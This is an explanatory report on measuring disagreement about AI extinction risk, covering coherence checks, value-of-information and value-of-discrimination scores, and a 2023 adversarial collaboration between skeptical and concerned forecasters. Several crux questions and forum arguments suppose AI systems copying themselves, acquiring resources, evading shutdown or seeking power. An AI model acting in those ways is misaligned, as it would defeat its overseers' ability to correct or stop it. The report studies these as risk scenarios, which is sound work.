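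A forecast of exactly 0 causes a different problem, because under the rules of probability it must stay at 0 after any evidence the forecaster thought possible. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) found that 7 of 163 forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly 0. If these forecasters meant "too small to bother with", the researcher needs their actual estimate before asking what would change it.

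Reference events could help people use very small numbers if the list covers a wide range of probabilities. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues give some annual risks of death in the United States: 1 in 3.5 million from terrorism, 1 in 8 million from floods and 1 in 9 million from earthquakes. But forecasters need to compare risks over the same period and for the same outcome. A person who faced the terrorism risk every year for 77 years would have about a 1 in 45,000 chance of dying from it, and that is still one person's risk of death rather than the risk of human extinction.

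Researchers can score estimates of familiar small risks, unlike forecasts of extinction. Karger suggests asking people in different ways about deaths from lightning or bee stings and seeing which way produces the most accurate answers. Early results from a project led by Pavel Atanasov suggested that some methods work better than others, but these results came from only a few hundred people.

### Checking the numbers

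Two checks can catch some of these errors. First, C and U can't both happen more often than U happens, so P(C) × P(U|C) can't be greater than P(U). Someone who breaks this rule has committed the conjunction fallacy. To find the highest P(U|C) that a person can consistently give, a researcher divides P(U) by P(C):

| Probability of C | Highest P(U given C) for a skeptic at 0.12% | Highest P(U given C) for a concerned person at 20% |
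|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 100% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 100% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.24% | 40% |

A skeptic's low estimate of the risk limits the chance they can consistently give to events that would raise it, perhaps more than they realise. A skeptic who starts at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to any event that would raise their estimate to 1%. One question in the 2023 study was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. A skeptic at 0.1% who would raise their own estimate to 5% if this happened could give it at most a 2% chance, but the skeptics' median was 5%.

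Rosenberg and colleagues applied this check to 647 sets of answers, each consisting of one person's P(U), P(C) and P(U|C) for one question. They asked people to revise any set that broke the rule, and dropped six sets in which the person declined or the new answers still broke it. They also dropped seven sets that implied a risk of exactly 0% or 100% if C didn't happen. Such answers are possible, but the researchers thought they were mistakes. In all, they removed 13 sets, or 2%, including four for questions about superforecasters changing their minds.

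Rosenberg and colleagues think 2% is about what one would expect from competent people who make a few honest mistakes. That may be right, but the figure is weak evidence because it leaves out errors that people corrected when asked. The check is also easy to pass. If someone picked all three probabilities uniformly at random between 0% and 100%, the set would be coherent half the time. For a concerned person whose forecast is 20%, any answer about an event with a 5% chance satisfies the rule in the table. The researchers also calculated P(U|not C) from the other three answers, so each complete set automatically satisfied the rule of total probability. If they had asked for P(U|not C) too, they could have tested whether the four answers were consistent.

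The second check compares a person's estimate today with the average estimate they expect to have later. One skeptic in the 2023 study began at 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million. On a call, they asked how likely events in the next seven years were to change their own forecast. They guessed about 50%, and thought any change would almost certainly be upwards. As they put it, "Then the obvious occurred to me: maybe that means my forecast is too low." They raised it tenfold, and by the end of the study it was 0.0001%.

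Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that they will raise their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe tenfold, and otherwise expects to leave it unchanged. Their expected future estimate is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times today's. If they trust their future judgment, today's estimate should already equal that expected value. Expecting to lower the estimate in the other half of cases can't fix this, because even a fall to zero would leave the average at five times today's figure. To be consistent, they must raise today's estimate, expect a smaller rise, or think the rise less likely.

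A person can still expect to revise in one direction most of the time, provided that a less likely but larger revision in the other direction balances it. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% might think it 95% likely that nothing alarming will happen by 2030 and that their estimate will then fall to 0.05%. To be coherent, they must expect it to rise to 1.05% in the other 5% of cases.

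### Coherent answers can still be wrong

These checks compare a person's estimates only with one another, so they can show that at least one estimate is wrong but not that any are right. A forecaster who gives 1% for P(U), P(U|C) and P(U|not C) passes both checks, and so does one who gives 60% for all three. The concerned and skeptical groups passed almost every time, although their estimates were far apart.

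Mellers, Baker and colleagues' results suggest that people who forecast short-term events accurately also tend to be coherent. But Rosenberg and colleagues say there is little evidence about whether conditional forecasts like those in their study are accurate or well calibrated. If C has a 1% chance of happening, about 99 out of 100 such forecasts will never be tested. Even if C happens, nobody will know whether U has happened until much later.

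The answers also changed when people had more time. Rosenberg and colleagues asked twice about two AI-caused disasters with large, rising death tolls. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of catastrophe after such disasters was 37% when participants spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. The skeptics' median rose from 0.32% to 1.3%, so the ratio between the two medians fell from 116 to 13.

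When the concerned group had more time, its median probability that AI systems would copy themselves and evade shutdown fell from 40% to 25%. Its estimate of catastrophe if that happened rose from 20% to 25%, though the question's wording had also changed slightly. Karger points out that nobody knows whether careful thought produces better estimates of very small risks than a quick guess, though it seems sensible to put more trust in the answers given with more time.

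### Recommended wordings

Researchers disagree about the best format for probabilities. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that counts, such as 12 in 10,000, may work better than percentages for risks below 1%. It also warns against comparing "1 in 500" with "1 in 700", because some readers think the second risk is larger. However, *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes a weather experiment in which people understood probabilities better than frequencies. Showing both percentages and counts is therefore safer, with the same denominator for every count. Out of 10 million futures, for example, 20% is 2 million, 0.12% is 12,000 and 0.0001% is 10.

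Marking a probability scale with words as well as numbers can help people place their estimates. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a scale of this kind, which its designers used to collect many probabilities from medical experts. For AI catastrophe, an ordinary line from 0% to 100% would be too crude, because on a ten-centimetre line 0.12% is about a tenth of a millimetre from the end. A better scale would give equal space to each tenfold step from one in 10 million to one in ten, and then continue in ordinary percentages. It should also have a separate box for people who really mean zero.

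The wordings below use the AI law as an example. The researcher should ask for the first two answers before anyone imagines the law passing.

| Purpose | Wording |
|---|---|
| Today's estimate | "What is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100? In how many of 10 million possible futures would that be?" |
| Chance of the crux | "What is the probability that this law passes by the end of 2030?" |
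| Versions of the event | "Describe the most likely ways the law could come to pass. How likely is each, and how likely is some way you haven't listed?" |
| Evidential reading, if C happens | "Suppose you learn on 1 January 2031 that the law has passed, and nothing else. Allow for what this suggests about why it passed. What is your estimate of catastrophe now?" |
| Evidential reading, if C doesn't happen | "Suppose you learn instead that the law has not passed. What is your estimate now?" |
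| Causal reading | "Suppose a lottery decided whether the law passed, so that the result reveals nothing about how dangerous AI is. What is your estimate with the law, and without it?" |
| Reverse check | "Is the law more likely to pass in futures that end in catastrophe or in futures that don't?" |
| Expected change | "How likely is your estimate to be higher in 2031 than it is today, and by how much? How likely is it to be lower, and by how much?" |

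The researcher can then show each person what their answers imply and let them choose which to change. A skeptic whose numbers conflict might raise P(U), lower P(C) or lower P(U|C), and the choice affects where the disagreement lies. If the researcher corrected the numbers automatically, they might be coherent but not match what the person believes. The researcher should also keep the original answers, because a conflict that many people share may mean the question is confusing.

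## Measuring how much a question matters to the disagreement

Coherent answers about a crux give a researcher four numbers: P(U), P(C), P(U|C) and P(U|not C). Rosenberg and colleagues turn these into two scores. Value of information (VOI) is how much learning the answer to the crux is expected to change one person's belief about U. VOI was also used to rank the questions from the conditional trees interviews. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer is expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people's beliefs about U.

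### Value of information

VOI is based on the logarithmic scoring rule, in which a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave U a 20% chance scores log 0.20 if U happens and log 0.80 if it doesn't. Both scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is 20%. The forecaster sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise the probability of catastrophe to 28% if that happened. By the law of total probability, the forecaster's probability of catastrophe if it doesn't happen is (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%.

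Suppose C happens and the forecaster moves from 20% to 28%. With base-10 logarithms, the move improves their score by log(0.28/0.20) = 0.14613 if U then happens, and worsens it by log(0.80/0.72) = 0.04576 if U doesn't. They now think U is 28% likely, so they expect to gain 0.28 × 0.14613 − 0.72 × 0.04576 = 0.00797. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new belief from the old. For a new probability q and an old probability p:

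KL(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If C doesn't happen, the move from 20% to 15.7% is worth 0.00267. VOI is the average of the two gains, weighted by how likely each answer is:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U))

Here that is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045, or about 0.015 bits.

Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between C and U. They measure uncertainty about U by its entropy, −P(U) × log P(U) − P(not U) × log P(not U). Mutual information is today's entropy minus the average entropy after the answer to C is known. The two definitions agree because P(U) is the weighted average of the two later estimates, so the terms containing log P(U) and log P(not U) add up to today's entropy, and the remaining terms add up to minus the average entropy after the answer. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the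 forecaster would learn exactly as much about C from finding out whether U happens as about U from finding out the answer to C.

In the example, entropy is 0.217 today. It would rise to 0.258 after a "yes", because 28% is closer to even odds than 20%, and fall to 0.189 after a "no". The average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.0045 lower than today's entropy. McCaslin and colleagues equate the KL term with the fall in entropy for a "yes" alone, but the two are equal only when averaged over both answers, since a "yes" here is informative even though it makes the forecaster less certain.

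### The most that any question could achieve

The highest possible VOI is the entropy of the forecaster's current forecast for U, because learning the answer to U would remove all of that uncertainty. For the forecaster at 20%, this maximum is 0.217. The question about AI copying itself has a VOI of 0.0045, or 2.08% of the maximum.

The maximum is much lower for someone who starts at 0.1%. If an oracle that always tells the truth about U were about to announce the answer, this person would be 99.9% sure of hearing "no catastrophe", which would improve their score by only 0.00043. They would see a 0.1% chance of hearing "catastrophe", which would improve it by 3. Their expected gain is 0.999 × 0.00043 + 0.001 × 3 = 0.0034. For someone at 25%, the maximum is 0.24, about 70 times higher. Raw VOI therefore makes almost any question look unimportant to a skeptic, so Rosenberg and colleagues also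 report VOI as a percentage of the maximum.

A skeptic with a low estimate of catastrophe can't coherently give a question a high value of information (VOI) by expecting a big change of mind. Today's estimate must equal the probability-weighted average of the possible later estimates, so a tenfold rise can have at most a one-in-ten chance. A low VOI therefore partly reflects a low starting estimate and isn't evidence of a closed mind.

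Percentages for different questions can't simply be added. The answers to two questions that each score 5% may provide much the same information, in which case learning both would be worth little more than learning one.

### Red flags

VOI depends on both how likely a crux is and how much it would change someone's mind. Rosenberg and colleagues call an event a "red flag" if it would make someone much more worried, however unlikely it is, and a "green flag" if it would make them much less worried. The last two rows below use medians from their study as if they were one person's answers.

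| Forecaster and event | P(U) today | P(C) | P(U given C) | VOI | Percent of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above: AI copies itself and avoids shutdown | 20% | 35% | 28% | 0.0045 | 2.1% |
| Concerned: experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 25% | 5% | 2% | 0.0048 | 1.9% |
| Skeptical: AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 0.1% | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.000023 | 0.7% |

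The disasters would multiply the skeptic's estimate by 13, but as a share of the maximum, the question scores a third as much as one that would move the first forecaster from 20% to 28%. The score is low because the skeptic doesn't expect the disasters to happen. If they did happen, the skeptic would gain 0.0093, more than twice what they could expect to gain from an oracle.

Questions put to forecasters this year should have high VOI, but a list of events that would trigger an emergency meeting should include the red flags even when their VOI is negligible.

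### Value of discrimination

To calculate VOD, a researcher first needs a measure of how far apart two people are. Rosenberg and colleagues use an example in which Alice puts extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. If Bob is right, Alice would improve her expected score by 0.51 by adopting his estimate. If Alice is right, Bob would gain 0.20 by adopting hers. Nobody knows who is right, so the measure adds the two gains, which makes 0.71. For any two estimates a and b, the sum simplifies to the gap between them multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of their odds:

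D = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a) = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

VOD is the disagreement today minus the average disagreement after the answer:

VOD = D today − [p × D if C happens + (1 − p) × D if it doesn't]

Here p is a compromise between the two people's estimates of P(C). Let C be explosive, "transformative" economic growth by 2030. Alice and Bob agree that extinction would be very likely if it happened and very unlikely if it didn't:

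| | Alice | Bob | Disagreement (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(C) | 1% | 44% | |
| P(U) today | 1% | 40% | 0.710 |
| P(U given C) | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| P(U given not C) | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.005 |

The compromise is the geometric mean of their odds. Alice's odds on C are 1 to 99, or 0.0101, and Bob's are 44 to 56, or 0.786. The square root of their product is 0.089, which corresponds to a probability of 8.2%. The average disagreement afterward is 0.082 × 0 + 0.918 × 0.005, or just under 0.005. VOD is about 0.705, or 99.3% of the original disagreement. A question reaches the maximum, 100%, if it would bring complete agreement whatever the answer. The question of what the evaluator finds would reach it for Ana and Ben, the invented pair who disagreed only about how likely the finding was.

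### Questions that narrow a disagreement and questions that widen it

Rosenberg and colleagues call a question with a positive VOD a convergent crux and one with a negative VOD a divergent crux. A question can be convergent even if both people become less worried, as long as the more worried person's concern falls by more.

Economists have shown that people who interpret evidence in the same way usually shouldn't expect it to drive them apart. *Information Validates the Prior* (2020) proves a theorem about two people who disagree about U but agree on how likely a "yes" to C would be if U were coming and if it were not. Both expect the gap between their estimates to shrink, or at least not to grow, because each expects the answer to move the other's estimate toward their own. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, points out that only one of them can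 be correct.

The result carries over to VOD. If two people interpret C the same way, the answer multiplies both their odds by the same factor, so the ratio of their odds stays fixed and D shrinks in proportion to the gap between their estimates. Each expects that gap not to grow, as would anyone whose P(C) lay between theirs. A negative VOD therefore implies that the two people interpret C differently. The reverse doesn't hold, because people who interpret C differently can still end up closer together.

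### Whose probability of the crux?

Two pairs of participants from the 2023 study, identified here by aliases, show how much depends on the compromise p. Blake, a skeptic who put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%, considered whether evaluators would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% if they did and fall to 19.4% if they didn't, while Blake's would stay within a few hundredths of a percentage point of 0.2%. Claire, a skeptic who put the risk at one in a billion, and Riley, a concerned participant who put it at 30%, considered whether well-known alignment researchers would halve their own risk estimates. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they didn't, while Claire's wouldn't change in either case.

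The table gives each pair's VOD as a percentage of the maximum, with the value of p in brackets. Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean for p, and the other rows apply their formula with a different p.

| Value used for P(C) | Blake and Yael | Claire and Riley |
|---|---|---|
| The skeptic's own | +9.6% (15%) | −12.8% (1%) |
| Geometric mean of odds | +5.35% (22.2%) | −10.3% (4.8%) |
| Ordinary average | +4.7% (23.3%) | −6.6% (10.5%) |
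| The concerned person's own | −0.2% (31.5%) | −0.3% (20%) |

Based on their own forecasts, Yael and Riley have almost no reason to expect their gaps with the skeptic to change. The skeptic will hardly move, and neither Yael nor Riley can coherently expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average. The narrowing and the widening both come from giving weight to the skeptic's lower P(C). Yael would become more worried if C happened, so the skeptic, who doubts that it will, expects Yael to become less worried, which would narrow the gap. C would reassure Riley, so the skeptic expects Riley to become more worried, which would widen it. The score doesn't reflect any prospect of the skeptic changing their mind in either pair.

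Rosenberg and colleagues chose the geometric mean because they think of probabilities as multiplicative, and because the compromises for "yes" and "no" add up to 100%, which is also true of an ordinary average. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary average when one doesn't know which of two experts to trust. The choice matters most when one person's estimate is extreme. If one person puts C at one in a million and the other at 60%, the geometric mean is 0.12% and the ordinary average is 30%. Researchers could avoid having to choose by reporting VOD under each person's own P(C), which would also show who expects the question to help.

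Rosenberg and colleagues can also calculate VOI by combining one group's conditional forecasts with the other group's P(C), which shows how much one side expects the other to learn. For the question about evaluators, the skeptics' median VOI was 0.00000076. With the concerned group's P(C), it was 0.000091, about 120 times higher. The researchers see such differences as opportunities for a bet, since each side thinks the other is wrong about how surprised it will be.

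### Logarithms or percentage points

Rosenberg and colleagues use logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%, which is 30 times larger in percentage points. But their formula still gives the second change a higher score, 0.0015 compared with 0.00017. The first change scores higher only after each score is divided by that person's maximum, at 4.9% compared with 0.8%. The percent of maximum therefore does more than the logarithm to make scores comparable between skeptics and concerned people.

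The choice of scale can also determine whether a question seems to narrow or widen a disagreement. Carla and Dev, the invented pair at 21% and 3%, both gave an evaluator's finding a 50% chance. Their expected gap after learning the answer is 18 points, the same as today. On the logarithmic measure, however, the question has a VOD of −4.7%, because a "no" would leave them at 12% and 1%, which are further apart as a ratio of odds.

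Results on the two scales are easy to mix up. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the question about evaluators would narrow Blake and Yael's gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, but they got this by reducing the percentage-point gap by 5.35%, a figure calculated on the logarithmic scale. The gap would be 30.3 points after one answer and 19.2 after the other. The weighted average is about 21.7, so the expected narrowing is 1.0 point rather than 1.2.

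Logarithms also make VOD very sensitive to the number of zeros in a skeptic's forecast. Riley, at 30%, is about 30 percentage points from both a skeptic at 0.1% and a skeptic at one in a billion, but D is 0.79 for the first pair and 2.59 for the second. A skeptic at exactly zero would be infinitely far from anyone above zero. This sensitivity is a real weakness in a study where one participant entered a forecast with an extra zero by mistake.

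### Small errors in the inputs

Calculating P(U|not C) from the other three answers, as the researchers did in 2023, works well when C is unlikely but badly when it is likely. Suppose someone puts P(U) at 20% and P(C) at 90%. If they say that C would raise their estimate of U to 21%, their calculated estimate without C is 11%, and the question's score is 0.6% of the maximum. If they say 22%, the calculated estimate is 2%, and the score is 3.3% of the maximum. Many people would round away that one-point difference, yet it multiplies the score by about five.

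Asking for the fourth number would expose such problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *voivod*, a software package for calculating these scores, has separate VOI functions for people who gave three numbers and people who gave all four. People also have to give P(U) at the same time as their other answers. The institute's *adversarial-collab* data include a separate P(U) for each question because participants changed their estimates during the study.

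When Dai and colleagues tested language models, they couldn't use market prices to learn the probability of a crux or where the price would have gone after the opposite answer. They therefore used VOI to grade the models that generated the cruxes rather than each crux. Over many cruxes, the average gain from the answers that occurred should approach the average VOI, because likely answers occur more often. This method needs many resolved questions, which researchers studying extinction don't have.

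### Medians and small groups

A group's median forecasts can be inconsistent with each other even when each member's forecasts are consistent. One question was whether superforecasters in 2030 would consider it more than 90% likely that a technology capable of causing human extinction will exist by 2100. The skeptics' median risk estimate was 0.75% if the answer was yes and 0.19% if it was no. Both are higher than the group's median unconditional estimate of about 0.1%, which would be impossible for one person with consistent forecasts. It can happen with medians because each one can come from a different person, and not everyone answered every question.

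The scores have the same problem. For the question about evaluators, the skeptics' median VOI was 0.00000076 and their median percent of maximum was 0.90%. Someone with both of those scores would have put the risk at about 0.0016%, which no skeptic forecast at the start or end of the study. It is safer to calculate each person's scores first and then look at how they vary.

With only eleven people in each group, the ranking of questions could also depend on who happened to take part. To check this, Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew eleven participants at random from each group, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculated the medians. The concerned group's top few questions nearly always stayed near the top. The skeptics' top question ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the samples, and the order lower down was mostly noise. Resampling the same participants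 can't show what people outside the study would have said, and the researchers hadn't chosen these participants at random.

### Information and decisions

Decision analysts use "value of information" differently, to mean the expected benefit of being able to choose after learning the answer. Under this definition, information has no value if it wouldn't change what anyone does. Jackson and Heath's *voi* software calculates several versions of this quantity, including the value of perfect information and the benefit of collecting a sample minus its cost.

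Suppose a government shares the estimates of the forecaster at 20%, a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a safeguard would halve its probability. If the safeguard costs 5 units, it is worth buying at 20%, where it saves 10 units on average, and also at 28% and 15.7%, the two possible estimates after learning the answer to C. The answer therefore has no value for the decision. If the safeguard costs 9 units, it is still worth buying at 20% and 28%, but not at 15.7%, where it saves only about 7.8 units on average. Waiting for the answer then raises the expected net benefit from 1 unit to 1.75, so the answer is worth 0.75 units if the delay does no harm. The question's logarithmic VOI is 0.0045 in both cases.

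One skeptic in the 2023 study saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, because both were "too damn high". A question whose answer moved this person from 1% to 25% would score very well on VOI but would not change the policy they wanted.

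## Bringing two opposed groups together

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues spent eight weeks trying to find out why eleven people who were worried about AI disagreed so strongly with eleven who were not. They ran the project as an adversarial collaboration, so each side had to show that it could describe the other's views fairly. The two groups hardly changed each other's estimates, but they produced hundreds of conditional forecasts with written reasons, which are more informative about the disagreement than the final estimates.

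### How the project worked

The skeptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on how AI could transform the world this century, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. Only the skeptics received this extra preparation, so the concerned group had to learn the skeptical case mostly from them.

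Most of the discussion took place on a private online forum. Moderators started threads on the main points of dispute and stepped in when an exchange became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other group. The two people summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls, and a few pairs talked without one. (In the published record, aliases beginning with A to K belong to skeptics and those beginning with P to Z to concerned participants.)

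Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the researchers picked about eleven, quickly turned them into forecasting questions, and asked everyone to spend ten minutes on each, which produced 33 questions in total. The researchers then wrote more rigorous versions of the most promising ones, and participants spent about an hour on each of four questions. These four were chosen partly on the basis of the ten-minute forecasts. Quick ratings had been a poor filter in the conditional trees project, so some of the discarded ideas may have been better than the ones kept.

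### How far people moved, and why

The concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. In percentage points, the gap shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. One member, who went from 60% to 30%, accounts for more than half of the group's total fall.

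Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. Their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46% while their median rose, so it isn't clear whether the group became more worried.

The reasons participants gave suggest that the discussion caused little of this change. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians and the public were starting to respond. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to these responses or to the regulation they now expected. One of these three, who had halved their estimate, cited a shift in public opinion and a public statement by leading figures in the field, which made a coordinated slowdown seem more likely. Of the other three, one gave more weight to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone, partly because of the forum discussions. Another re-examined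 how often early humans drove related species to extinction and found the record less bleak than expected. The last gave no reason.

The skeptics' reasons were more varied. One went from 0.4% to 1.1% after considering a period when AI systems have growing control over people but are not yet clearly superior, which might be dangerous for both. Another became more worried after discussing instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would adopt the same sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. But this person's forecast later fell to a final 2%, below their initial 3%, because they expected regulation to restrict open-source work and AI progress to stagnate. Regulation therefore reassured people in both groups, though this skeptic expected it to stall AI and the others expected it to make AI safer.

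Other people's opinions also had some influence. One skeptic, who had cut their estimate sharply, doubled it to 0.02% because most participants had higher estimates, citing the wisdom of crowds. The new estimate was still a thousandth of the concerned group's median.

Separating the effect of the discussion from that of the news would have required a comparison group of similar people who made forecasts over the same two months without talking to the other side. Even so, two attempts have now had much the same result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in the four months of the 2022 tournament.

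### Whether each side understood the other

After the project, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Both groups described the skeptical case similarly: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing every human is hard, the argument for danger rests on theory with little evidence, and people could probably bring dangerous systems under control. They also gave many of the same arguments for the concerned side, including the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of alignment, commercial pressure to be careless, and instrumental convergence.

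Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for the disagreement. They call their evidence for this "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems more accurate. The researchers themselves judged whether the summaries matched. They also compared lists pooled from each group, which can match even if some members couldn't have produced most of the list. In a stricter test, skeptics would try to tell real skeptical arguments from imitations written by concerned participants.

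Each group's list also missed some of the other side's arguments. The skeptics argued that nobody has good evidence that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 is too soon for AI to become that dangerous, but neither argument was a theme in the concerned group's summary. Yet the researchers identify the goals of AI systems and the speed of AI progress as two of the main sources of the dispute. The skeptics left out the concerned group's argument that survival also requires many things to go right. They were much more likely to offer a precautionary argument, that even a small chance of disaster justifies great care. That argument gives someone who puts the risk at 1% a reason to support safety work, but it doesn't explain why anyone would put the risk at 20%.

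Skeptics argued that an AI system could have any of a vast number of goals, and that killing everyone would serve few of them. They said a system indifferent to people might leave them alone. Deception and violence also have drawbacks, so a capable system might find easier ways to achieve its goals. Concerned participants replied that an indifferent system would still be dangerous if it sought the resources people depend on or saw people as a threat to its plans. They added that even a system with a limited goal could seek power, and that someone will eventually build one with an unlimited goal that more constrained systems might be unable to stop.

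Kim, a skeptic, saw a tension in this argument, because a more powerful system is better able to exterminate people but has less need to. A concerned participant could answer that a very powerful system might still kill people as a side effect. Both could understand the whole exchange and still disagree about how likely each outcome is.

Participants sometimes didn't understand each other's views. In one recorded call, Blake, a skeptic, said that existing safeguards did not look sufficient and was unsure whether anyone would invent better ones in time, but still put the risk at about one in a thousand. Wesley, a concerned participant, could not see how anyone could hold these views together, and the moderator was still confused when the call ended. Wesley also thought that forecasts couldn't resolve most of their disagreements.

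Seven of the eleven skeptics said they were satisfied with the other group, and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were not. Some participants from both sides had evidently worked well together on calls and in forum threads, but a few still complained that the other group misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong.

### What would change each group's mind

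The table below gives the median value of information for seven of the questions, as a percentage of the maximum. All seven resolve by 2030.

| Question | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| At least two of the US, China, the EU and Russia officially declare war on each other for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
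| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 0.38% | 0.04% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |

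Each group would learn the most if its own peers changed their minds. One question asked whether at least three of five alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The five include Paul Christiano, who warned in 2026 of a near-term loss of control. The concerned group's median would fall to 6% if this happened and rise to 32% if it didn't. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question would not change their estimates at all. One of them, Gus, explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if their arguments weren't convincing today, a change of mind might not be convincing either, depending on their reasons.

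Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants would treat a change of mind among their peers as a sign of important new evidence, rather than just follow the crowd, but their data can't settle this. Either way, a question about peers explains a disagreement poorly, because it shows whom people trust but not what would persuade the people they trust. An interviewer could ask the concerned participants what they think would lead Christiano and the others to halve their estimates, and use the answer as the crux.

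The groups' other top questions reflect their main arguments. Concerned participants wanted to know about alignment, and skeptics about lethal technology and visible misbehaviour by AI systems. Apart from the questions about peers, the researchers found no overlap between the two lists. But they ranked the questions by raw value of information, which is tiny for anyone whose initial forecast is 0.1%. If the questions are ranked by share of the maximum possible value instead, the one about evaluators ranks high for both groups, second among the skeptics' 2030 questions and in the top five for the concerned group.

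Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. They included whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030, and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release. People often discuss both in debates about AI risk. Another was whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of instrumental convergence in AI models. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important, so the question was probably badly worded. Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to show it, and Wesley said the answer depended so much on who was judging that the forecasts were almost meaningless.

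Individuals often had a better crux than their group did. The median score for a person's most informative question was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics. These figures are probably too high, since the highest-scoring of about 35 rough answers is likely to be one whose errors raised its score. Still, they suggest that people in the same group differed in which questions would most change their minds.

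### The question most likely to narrow the gap

The question about evaluators named METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals, but a similar group's findings would also count. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, this question would reduce disagreement more than any other (33 pairs for the one-hour version and 16 for the ten-minute version). The next best question would do so for only seven pairs.

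Even so, answering the question would narrow the median pair's disagreement, between Blake and Yael, by only about one percentage point from 22.7. It would help some other pairs more. It would remove 23% of the disagreement between Flint, a skeptic who forecast a 1.1% chance of catastrophe, and Riley, who forecast 30%. Flint gave a "yes" a 1% chance and Riley gave it 55%. After a "no", Riley's forecast would fall to 24%, and the gap would shrink from about 29 points to 23. After a "yes", Riley's forecast would rise to 35% and Flint's only to 1.3%, so the gap would grow to about 34 points.

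Most of the narrowing expected from the best question comes from a "no". The skeptics' median probability of a "yes" was only 1%, and the concerned group's was 25%. If evaluators have still not found these abilities by the end of 2030, the concerned group will be somewhat reassured, but its median probability of catastrophe would fall only to 22.8%. A "yes" would change some skeptics' forecasts far more. Kim's probability of catastrophe would rise from 0.02% to 5%, because a self-copying system that nobody could detect or hunt down would be "an incredibly scary thing".

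The second-ranked question was whether the computing power needed to match the best performance on a leading benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a month. Nearly everyone thought this would be a bad sign, since it would probably mean that AI had found extraordinary ways to improve itself. Klainerman considers such self-improvement very unlikely. Learning the answer would remove only 1.4% of the median pair's disagreement.

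The researchers estimate that any one near-term crux could explain about 5% to 10% of the disagreement. They did not ask for forecasts conditional on more than one crux coming true, so they can't tell from their data how much all the cruxes would explain together. Some cruxes would explain the same part of the disagreement, but several alarming events together might move a skeptic much further than any one of them alone.

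### Opposite reasons behind one number

If evaluators did find those dangerous abilities, the concerned group's median estimate would stay at its starting value of 25%, according to the main table of results, but individual members' estimates would change. Five members would raise theirs by 5 to 20 percentage points, one would lower theirs by 8 points, Ume would go from 60% to 3%, and the other four would make smaller changes.

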